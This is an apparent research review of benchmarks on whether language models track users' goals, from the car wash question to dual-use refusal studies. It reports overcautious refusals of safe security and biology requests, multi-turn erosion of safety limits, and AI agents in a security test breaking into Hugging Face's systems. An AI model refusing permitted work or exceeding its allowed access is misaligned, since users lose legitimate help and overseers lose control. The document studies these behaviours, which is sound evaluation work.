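| Model | Mean score, car wash question | Car wash: first distance favouring "drive" | Coffee: first distance favouring "drive" | Mean shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
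| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

The results fit the second description. The two curves had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 in all seven models. Six models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the need for the car did influence their answers, but over short distances it had less influence than the distance.

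GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving at every distance, but Li and colleagues argue that it was right for the wrong reason. Its car wash curve still fell with distance, and stayed on the correct side only because the model showed little preference for walking in general, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The falling curve alone is weak evidence for this, because a long trip is an extra reason to drive, and someone who fully understood the question might also be surer about driving 5 kilometres than 50 metres. The model's other results are stronger evidence, as it chose "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs and did badly on Li and colleagues' other scenarios of the same type.

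The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, so these scores probably understate how well they would do in use. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, but it seems unlikely to defend that advice in a longer answer. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in two further scenarios, a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre shop scenario is questionable because the user has a flat tyre and the "correct" answer is to drive on it, although Li and colleagues elsewhere list driving on a flat tyre as something one can't do.

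Other sweeps varied the price of a cheaper venue that couldn't provide the service, or the distance over which the user had to carry a heavy purchase. The paired curves again had similar shapes, but the shift between them was large enough that most models chose correctly at every value. Whether a model answers correctly therefore depends on how strongly the constraint affects its choice relative to the competing detail, and that varies with the kind of constraint.

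### Disturbing the goal and disturbing the distance

In a second experiment on the same seven models, Li and colleagues changed either the phrase stating the goal or the phrase stating the distance. They blanked the phrase out, made it vaguer, or replaced it with one that had the opposite implication ("buy a coffee" for the goal, "100km away" for the distance).

Changing the distance moved every model towards "drive". Changing the goal usually had a smaller effect, with no consistent direction. In the six models that favoured walking, replacing the distance with a phrase that implied the opposite had 9 to 38 times the effect of doing the same to the goal. With the vaguer phrases, the ratio was between 1.2 and 19.

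Replacing "get my car washed" with "buy a coffee" changes only the goal, because the question and the rest of the prompt stay the same. A model that tracks intent should become more inclined to walk, so the inconsistent direction of the change seems to count against these models. But comparing the effects of goal and distance this way isn't fair. Going from 100 metres to 100 kilometres is a thousandfold increase, and the coffee version still sends the user to a "carwashing store", which is an odd place to buy coffee. Li and colleagues treat the ratios as only a rough guide for similar reasons, and rely on the sweeps instead.

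### A broad test with loose pairs

To see how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Its 500 prompts about everyday decisions cover four kinds of tempting detail (closeness, speed, cost and a name that sounds relevant) and five kinds of hidden constraint. Each of 14 models answered every prompt ten times in free form, and another language model graded the answers.

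On the 142 basic prompts where the constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst on *presence* constraints, where some object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash, averaging 61.5% against 82% to 93% for the other kinds. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the tempting detail became weaker, for example as the car wash moved from 50 metres to 2 miles away.

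HOB also has 141 rewrites that remove the constraint, on which accuracy averaged 73.9%. The models ranked very differently on the two sets. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score when the constraint applied (70.6%) and nearly the highest when it didn't (87.2%), while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.9% to 63.0%. This is consistent with some models leaning towards the constraint-respecting action and others towards the shortcut.

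However, the rewrites change too much to settle the matter. The two versions differ in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs that Li and colleagues audited met their later standard for minimal pairs. In the car wash pair, the user needs a clean car for a road trip in one version and a gift card for a friend's birthday in the other. The goal changes, as in a goal swap, but so do several other things.

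HOB also contains an accidental change to the request while the purpose stays the same. The question in its "explicit" version of the car wash scenario is how to get the car to the car wash, instead of whether to walk or drive. A model that follows requests literally would get that right, so a better score on this version wouldn't show that stating the constraint had helped.

### A hundred minimal pairs

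CORE-100, Li and colleagues' stricter replacement, consists of 100 scenarios, each with an Active version and a Removed version whose lengths differ by at most two words. One pair uses the couch and the lamp, of which only the couch needs a vehicle.

Li and colleagues started with 141 candidates and recruited 22 trained annotators. Five people rated each version, choosing the better action or answering "both", "neither" or "it depends". No one saw two versions of the same scenario within a round. A version passed only if at least four of the five agreed on the action, at most one abstained, and the average confidence was at least 3.5 out of 5. Two more people compared the paired versions and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues fixed the final set in three batches and recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch before running any model on it, so nobody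 could later adjust the scenarios to suit the results.

The original plan required an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5, but this would have eliminated every scenario that met the other criteria, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 3 before testing any model. The Removed versions were rated somewhat less natural than the Active ones (roughly 3.3 to 3.6, against about 4), presumably because people seldom ask for advice when nothing complicates the choice. A model might treat the Removed versions differently just because they sound less natural.

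The original car wash scenario seems to have failed this process. HOB's entry for it has the same identifier as one of 15 candidates that Li and colleagues rewrote, then dropped when the candidates failed again. The records don't include the criterion it failed, but disagreement among the raters is a plausible reason, given Opper's survey. If each rater had a 71.5% chance of saying "drive", a group of five would reach the four-out-of-five threshold only about 56% of the time.

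CORE-100 is similar to a goal swap but not a pure case, because its edits change a fact and keep the goal the same. Both tests require the model to connect what the user wants with what the situation allows. But a model that merely associates couches with vehicles and lamps with walking could pass the couch pair without using the goal. One way to check would be to add a user who only wants to measure the couch. That user can walk, but a model relying on the word "couch" would still recommend a vehicle.

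### What the pairs showed

Li and colleagues ran ten models on CORE-100 in July 2026. They gave each model every prompt seven times. Each time, the model had to choose between two labelled options and give its choice on the first line of its reply.

| Model | p_A (rank) | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 (2=) | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 (5) | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
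| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 (2=) | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (1) | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 (4) | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 (6) | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 (8) | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 (9) | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 (7) | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 (10) | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
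| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so the Active score overstated every model's accuracy. The excess ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and was statistically significant for all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect Active score but ranked fourth on balanced accuracy. Between the Active and balanced accuracy rankings, DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth.

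I put more weight on the excess than on the exact order. The 95% interval for selectivity is 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, so another set of scenarios could easily reverse their order. Li and colleagues' finding that nine of the ten models were less selective than people is also uncertain, because the human figure lies inside the intervals of several of the better models. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios.

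Each model's most common answer in each version helps show what kind of mistake it made. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-respecting action in both versions of 19 scenarios and never chose the shortcut in both. Llama 4 Scout chose the constraint-respecting action in both versions of 39 scenarios and the shortcut in both versions of 19. Only one model reversed the correct answers, getting both versions wrong, and it did so in one scenario. A plain flip rate would therefore have given nearly the same results as selectivity, but establishing this required checking the direction of the changes.

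A model that recommends the car even for collecting a lamp is at least not making full use of what the user told it. The prompts say whether the object is a couch or a lamp, and people who read them chose the shortcut about 90% of the time. Still, over-application may not be a failure to understand the user. Taking the car to collect a lamp uses a bit of petrol, while walking to collect a couch wastes the whole trip, so a model that isn't sure which situation it is in would be sensible to lean towards the car, as a cautious adviser would. How much over-application matters depends on how bad each error is, but selectivity weights the two equally.

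### Where the car wash mistake remains

The errors of under-application were concentrated in one place. This table pools the ten models and adds the average HOB accuracy for comparison.

| Kind of constraint | Example | HOB accuracy | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
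| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Over-application was similar everywhere, but models often missed the need for an object to be present. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of presence runs and in every run for the other four kinds. Llama 4 Scout was right in 28% of presence runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on them. When a scenario asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models on average said "drive" only 46% of the time. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios test presence, and Li and colleagues didn't plan the breakdown in advance, but HOB shows the same weakness with different prompts and free-form answers.

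To test whether stating the constraint helps, each scenario has a third version that gives it without naming the answer, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Any extra clause might change a model's answers, so a fourth version adds an irrelevant one of matching length and form, about the couch's light gray cover. (A later section discusses why such baseline edits are needed in general.) The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. Compared with it, the relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 0.16, GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.12 and Qwen3-32B's by 0.11. The other models had less room to improve and gained at most 0.07. So the weaker models could use the constraint when the prompt stated it, but had difficulty supplying it themselves.

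### Do better prompts fix it?

If models struggle to think of the requirement, a prompt that makes them consider the goal before answering should help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 runs per condition. The model never recommended driving when it had no system prompt or one that only made it an expert adviser. When Jo added STAR, a job interview framework for setting out the situation, task, action and result in order, the share of correct answers rose to 85%.

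Giving the model facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the success rate only to 30%. Jo argues that STAR worked better because it made the model write down the goal before answering. The "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in the 17 successful runs and about the person in the three failures.

Jo (2026) qualified this in a follow-up 11 days later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. The same short prompt gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. But inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines, accuracy with STAR was only 0% or 30%, depending on the user profile. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion first. In one manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked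 through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive.

Neither study includes a version in which walking is right, so we can't tell whether STAR made Claude attend to the purpose of the trip or just made it more likely to recommend driving. Jo's reading of the "task" lines favours the first explanation, but a gift-card question would have tested it much more directly.

Li and colleagues ran that check on three prompts, using four models and both versions of every CORE-100 scenario. They instructed the models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model significantly increased selectivity, which rose by 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions had no noticeable effect on its performance on the Active versions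 (+0.004), but made it over-apply constraints more often (+0.049).

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. Li and colleagues kept it separate from the others because it reveals what the test is about. On DeepSeek R1, it increased over-application by 0.31 and cut selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The Active score hardly changed, so testing only Active versions would have missed the harm.

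On HOB, the list of conditions raised the overall share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's overall gain was misleading, because its score on prompts with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0% and only the other prompts improved. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, so its gain is harder to dismiss.

The format of CORE-100 may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-5.4 made all its Active errors on presence scenarios, which left plenty of room to improve there, but none of the four prompts closed more than about a twentieth of that gap without making other scenarios worse. That is surprising next to Jo's jump from 0% to 85%. However, CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply. If Li and colleagues kept that rule when they added the prompts, a model could work through the conditions before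 choosing only if it reasoned privately before replying. Otherwise, it had to state its conclusion first, which is what undermined STAR in Jo's second study. A rerun with the choice on the last line would show whether the prompts are ineffective or the reasoning they elicit comes too late to affect the choice.

### Impossible requests

The most optimistic claims about prompting come from another study with only one version of each request. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible and added numbers that could lead a model to calculate. A user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, or to fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A correct reply points out the problem and doesn't give a plan.

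The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in less than 30%. Models did worse when requests contained more irrelevant figures, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that distance pulls models away from the goal. These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed.

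Many replies mentioned the problem and then ignored it. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all cases and avoided the trap in 27.1%. Wu and colleagues retested four models on such cases, with the original framing removed or the trap pointed out, and over 90% of the new replies were correct. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and that the framing suppresses it. This is convincing for the retested cases, but the original replies in those cases had all mentioned the problem. The retest therefore provides little evidence about replies that never mentioned it.

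Wu and colleagues then tried three system prompts on two models, and all three raised the scores substantially. The most effective told the model to check first whether the task was feasible. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks, just as a model that always recommends driving gets full marks on the car wash question. One would need a matching set of feasible requests, such as one with a ladle in place of the slotted spoon, to know whether the prompts improved the models' judgment or only made them object more often.

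### Graders that see the wrong rubric

Paired tests can also go wrong during grading. Testers often use a language model to grade free-form answers and tell it what each item is about, and they may be tempted to write one description for both versions of a pair.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose choices a simple program had already read off, so they knew which were correct. When GPT-5.4 received only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the program's every time. When it received a description that mentioned the constraint from the Active version, its grades still matched on all 360 responses in which the constraint applied, but on only 25 of the 120 responses to Removed versions, where it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong.

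A tester who used that grader would conclude that nearly every model over-applies constraints nearly all the time. The tester can avoid this by giving the grader a separate description of each version, or by having the model pick a labelled option so that no grader is needed. HOB's grader did get separate descriptions, and two human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time overall, but only 87% and 75% of the time on answers to prompts without a constraint. This is another reason to treat HOB's results for those prompts with care.

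### Models released since July 2026

There appears to be no published paired test of any model released after July 2026, so the CORE-100 scores describe systems that are no longer the strongest available. Newer models tend to do better within these studies. On Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, up from 44.5% for its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. It is reasonable to expect today's best models to do better than the ones in the tables.

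DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, slightly above the human raters, but it avoided the trap in only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' requests, which put it tenth of 12. At least under these conditions, choosing between two practical options and interrupting a user to say that a plan can't work are evidently different skills, and a high score on one is not much of a guide to the other.

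The original question has lost most of its value for testing new models. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said that models had already learned it from online discussion. They can't all have done so, since 22 of 35 models still answered "walk" in a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*. But in another poll by Opper, one of the reasons a reply gave for driving was that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 "pass the test". Paired scoring gives some protection, because a memorised "drive" would raise a model's score on the washing question but could lower it on the gift-card question. It would give less if models also learned the gift-card version. Li and colleagues are releasing their pairs publicly, so later tests will need new scenarios.

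## Stated purpose when a request could cause harm

In the car wash test, a model can take the user's stated purpose at face value because nobody gains from misstating it. A user who falsely claims to want a gift card would arrive on foot, without the car they wanted to wash. A model can't assume the stated purpose is true for *dual-use* requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. Someone who asks how a software flaw works may want to repair it or to break in through it, and could use the same words for either purpose.

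This makes dual-use requests well suited to goal swaps. For each purpose, the tester records whether the model helps fully, helps in part or refuses. In a real case described in *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face asked leading models for help with its defence, but they refused, so it switched to models with downloadable weights. Its purpose was good, but a model in that position usually has no way to check the user's purpose.

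The prediction is less simple here than for the car wash, because there are some purposes the model shouldn't serve, and it has only a statement of the purpose from someone who may have a reason to lie. The best it can do is weigh the purposes the asker might really have, taking into account any harm to other people.

### What a stated purpose reveals

Suppose that 1% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and that 90% of them and 95% of the others would state a harmless purpose. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who states a harmless purpose means harm:

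P(harm | harmless purpose stated) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0090 / 0.9495 ≈ 0.95%.

The statement lowers the estimated chance that the user has a bad aim only from 1% to 0.95%, because people with bad aims are almost as likely to make it as anyone else.

An admission of harmful intent is different. Suppose 2% of the people who mean harm say so, 0.01% of the others say something similar, perhaps as a joke, and everyone else gives no purpose. Suppose also that a full answer is worth 1 unit to someone who means no harm and causes H units of harm if someone misuses it. If p is the chance that the asker means harm, answering is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) > pH, that is, when H < (1 − p)/p.

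| What the asker states | Share of those who mean harm | Share of the others | Chance that the asker means harm | Answer fully if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless purpose | 90% | 95% | 0.95% | 104 |
| No purpose | 8% | 4.99% | 1.6% | 62 |
| A harmful purpose | 2% | 0.01% | 67% | 0.5 |

If misuse would do 30 times as much harm as an honest answer does good, the model should answer whether the asker states a harmless purpose or none, and refuse if the asker admits a harmful one. If misuse would do 1,000 times as much harm, it should refuse whatever the asker states. Stating a harmless purpose, rather than none, changes what the model should do only when this ratio is between 62 and 104.

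I made up these percentages, but the asymmetry should hold for most realistic values, because people who mean harm have a reason to claim a good purpose, while honest askers rarely claim a harmful one. Evidence harder to fake would change the estimate more. If half of the honest askers could verify that they work in software security, and only a tenth of those who mean harm could, verification would lower the estimate to 0.2%.

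A sensible model should react strongly when a user admits a harmful purpose, but a harmless stated purpose should only slightly change how much it trusts the user. A model can refuse a very dangerous request whatever the stated purpose without failing to track intent. But it probably has failed if it helps in the same way after the user announces a plan to hurt someone, unless the help makes no practical difference.

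A harmless purpose can still change the reply a lot, because it indicates what would be useful. A marketing student who asks how people impersonate celebrities online probably wants to know about branding and parody accounts. The reply can cover those whether or not the student is telling the truth, because the information is safe to give anyone.

### From changed requests to changed contexts

Early tests of excessive refusal changed the request. The best-known is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. According to QCRI's online guide, *XS Test*, it contains safe prompts with similar vocabulary to unsafe ones, along with contrasting unsafe prompts. For instance, a question about killing a computer process looks a little like one about killing a person. A model that follows only the literal request could do well on such pairs, because the two questions mean different things.

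*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 queries that look harmful with a safe context and an unsafe one. The contexts follow the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who shares it with whom and under what conditions. Context had a large effect on whether people judged a reply to be safe (p < 0.0001).

Models also judged the items. Their agreement with the majority of about 21 human raters per item ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *CASE-Bench*, Stanford AIMS Lab's online summary of the results. If the human majority changed its verdict with the context for every query, a model that ignored the context would agree exactly half the time, so these models did use it. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between commercial models' judgments and people's in the safe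 contexts.

These results don't show how much a model should trust a user. The test item includes the context, so the raters presumably took it as fact, whereas a chat assistant often has only the user's claim. The models were also judging whether a reply would be acceptable, not writing one.

### Do the replies change?

The closest thing to a full goal swap is an experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It gave nine models each query with no motive, a harmless motive and a harmful motive. Of these queries, 45 look innocent. One example is "How do vaccines work?", which a medical student might ask for an assignment and a speechwriter might ask to spread false claims about vaccines. Another 440 queries came from CASE-Bench and look harmful.

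On the innocent-looking queries, the models often complied when the motive was harmless and refused in various ways when it was harmful. On the other queries, they refused more often overall, but the motive still affected the kind of refusal. This roughly matches how they should respond according to the Bayes calculation. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

Wording alone could produce some of the same pattern. Several of the harmful motives contain words like "blackmail" and "identity theft", which might trigger a refusal whatever the sentence means. Testing a harmless motive with the same words would help separate the two explanations. For example, the person asking which documents prove someone's identity could be a bank clerk writing a leaflet on preventing identity theft.

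Some models also refuse so many requests that a harmful purpose could hardly make them refuse more. On identical biology prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) reports refusal rates from 0.6% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts written as legitimate research requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is good at telling risky requests from safe ones.

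CyberDualEval shows a similar problem in computer security. Five of the seven closed models refused every request that Saebo and colleagues classed as risky, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. Saebo and colleagues also varied what the prompt said about the user and found that this affected some models more than others.

### What a harmless purpose adds

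The most detailed figures on harmless purposes come from CarryOnBench, a benchmark by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*. It pairs each of 398 queries that look harmful with a harmless purpose. For each pair, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve that purpose, and removed any that could enable misuse. They measured how much of the checklist a reply covered and how harmful the reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. This table shows seven of the 14 models.

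| Model | Checklist covered, query alone | Checklist covered, purpose stated | Harmfulness, query alone | Harmfulness, purpose stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
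| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Stating the purpose roughly doubled coverage in all seven models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the three OpenAI models became much more useful with little or no increase in harmfulness (0.2 points or less). DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B also gave more harmful replies, which suggests they treated the stated purpose partly as a reason to relax their limits.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models withhold information because they misread the user's intent. That is probably part of the explanation, but the checklist was written for a purpose that the query alone doesn't mention. Even a model that never withheld information out of caution would miss many items, because nothing in the query shows that the user wants them. The benchmark also has no version with a harmful purpose, so it can't show whether a harmful purpose changes a model's response as much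 as a harmless one does.

When the user explained the harmless purpose over several turns, the decline in safety varied widely between models. The share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose from 7.9% at the first turn to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. These figures overstate the effect of the explanations, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply and longer conversations contain more replies. For Qwen3-Next-80B, average harmfulness rose by 2.4 points in conversations with explanations and by 1.8 points in those without.

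Each of the 115 sets in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. The wording differs between versions, so the request isn't strictly fixed while the goal changes, although human raters agreed that the versions in each set shared a topic. One measure, Triplet Safety, is the share of sets in which a model's replies to all three versions are safe. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so the score should be read alongside a measure of usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives unsafe replies 0, GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the 20 models, 0.56.

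### Judging the reply instead of the asker

A model that can't verify a user's purpose may do better to consider what its reply would make possible. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Their main criticism of the older method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse, is that it depended too much on a prompt's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one of two prompts about igniting fireworks material and refused the other, although both asked for the same information.

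In safe-completion training, the model gets a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s is its compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that detailed instructions for something dangerous score h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and an overview with safety advice scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. Helpfulness can be indirect, for example when the model explains why it is declining and suggests a safer alternative.

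The user's purpose still matters in this scheme because it affects what counts as helpful, and because OpenAI's policy makes an exception for openly harmful aims. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse politely, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. The policy is therefore close to the asymmetric response derived above. Stating a harmful purpose can lead the model to withhold information it would normally give, but stating a harmless one isn't supposed to get the user anything that would make serious harm easier.

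Yuan and colleagues compared otherwise matched models with and without safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The training improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on malicious ones. Safe replies to the malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. These results support the training method, but the harmless, dual-use and malicious prompts were different requests, so the results don't show how a model would respond if only the purpose changed.

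On CarryOnBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini scored low on harmfulness, and a stated purpose made their replies more useful but hardly more harmful. One would expect this from OpenAI's method, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to that method.

The reply is also hard to judge. In CyberDualEval, security experts rated how far a minimal demonstration of a software flaw would take someone towards a working attack. The ratings do reflect how much a demonstration helps. With one from the highest of the four levels, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a working attack in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without a demonstration. But two experts rating the same request agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

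Keeping an answer general isn't reliably safe either. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, 19% of replies were unsafe. The models chose how to reply, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the requests that drew each type of answer. Still, the results suggest that finding a harmless purpose to serve does more to make a reply safe than leaving out detail.

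### How askers judge a refusal

The 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues also contains a user study that seems to undermine the idea of reacting to a user's purpose. The researchers gave 480 people a query and a motive, showed them a chatbot's reply and asked them to rate it on seven-point scales. Each person rated eight replies, half of them to queries with a harmful motive, for a total of 3,840. The replies took five forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to something related, partial compliance (general information without announcing a refusal), and full help.

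The type of reply explained 21.9% of the variation in ratings of how ethically appropriate the reply was, while the asker's motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting intent.

The second figure measures whether ratings were higher or lower on average when the motive was harmful. If people want a chatbot to help honest askers and refuse malicious ones, a harmful motive should raise the rating of a refusal and lower the rating of full help. These two effects can cancel, leaving the average difference near zero even though the motive mattered.

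That is largely what happened. In another analysis, Zheng and colleagues let the effect of each type of reply depend on the motive. Adding up the coefficients that apply to each case gives these average ratings of appropriateness, relative to full help for a harmless motive:

| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
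| Refusal with reasons | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Redirection | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Flat refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

A flat refusal lost about one point less when the motive was harmful, and full help lost 0.31 points. So participants took the motive into account, in the expected direction. Zheng and colleagues write that people with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals, but this is true only of some individual coefficients, not of the totals for flat refusals. They also acknowledge that detecting intent accurately still adds substantial value.

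Still, the type of reply mattered far more than the motive. People rated full help for a harmful motive well above a flat refusal (−0.31 against −1.97), probably in large part because the queries were mild. They included the benefits of a balanced diet and a request for classic jokes, and refusing to explain a balanced diet to someone planning a misleading advertisement prevents very little harm. In the earlier calculation, H is close to zero, so even an admission shouldn't change the answer much.

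The participants were also playing the person making the request. People who have just been refused, even in a role, may judge the refusal more harshly than a potential victim would, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants stayed in the role. The CASE-Bench raters judged whether a reply was safe in its context, and the context made a large difference to their judgments. I don't think the two studies conflict, because Zheng and colleagues' study is mostly about how a refusal feels, while CASE-Bench is about whether answering is acceptable.

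The user study is weak evidence against the claim that models should react to purpose, because whether a model should help someone plan a fraud doesn't depend on how satisfied the fraudster would be. It is better evidence about how to treat honest people whom a model refuses by mistake. Partial compliance lowered an honest asker's rating by 0.66 points and a flat refusal lowered it by 3.05, so a model that can't tell who is asking can keep honest people much more satisfied by partially complying than by flatly refusing.

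Current models often give a worse reason for refusing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most of the models usually justified a refusal by calling the request wrong or harmful. In the example where 1% of askers mean harm, a model that refused everyone this way would reproach 99 honest people for each one who deserved it. It would be true for every asker that the information itself is too risky to give out, so a refusal could give that reason instead.

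## Naming a user's goal, acting on it, and following it when it changes

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its reply. Asking the model what the user wants is more direct, but naming a goal and acting on it are separate abilities. A model that answers "walk" to the car wash question could probably still say that the user wants a clean car, since the prompt states that goal.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used a goal swap to study this difference. Both prompts in a pair end with the same words, in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one prompt, the person has just said they are proud of it and want recognition. In the other, they have asked for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to identify which of the two purposes the person had, using the model's internal activity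 just before it replied. The probe had an accuracy of 1.00 in all six small open models, even on phrasings left out of its training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

Three of the models nevertheless gave unrequested feedback to between 35% and 43% of the people who wanted recognition. When people wanted criticism, the models gave feedback 63% to 80% of the time. If that range covers the same three models, their selectivity was between 0.20 and 0.45. The purpose affected their replies, but much less than one would expect from the perfect probe score.

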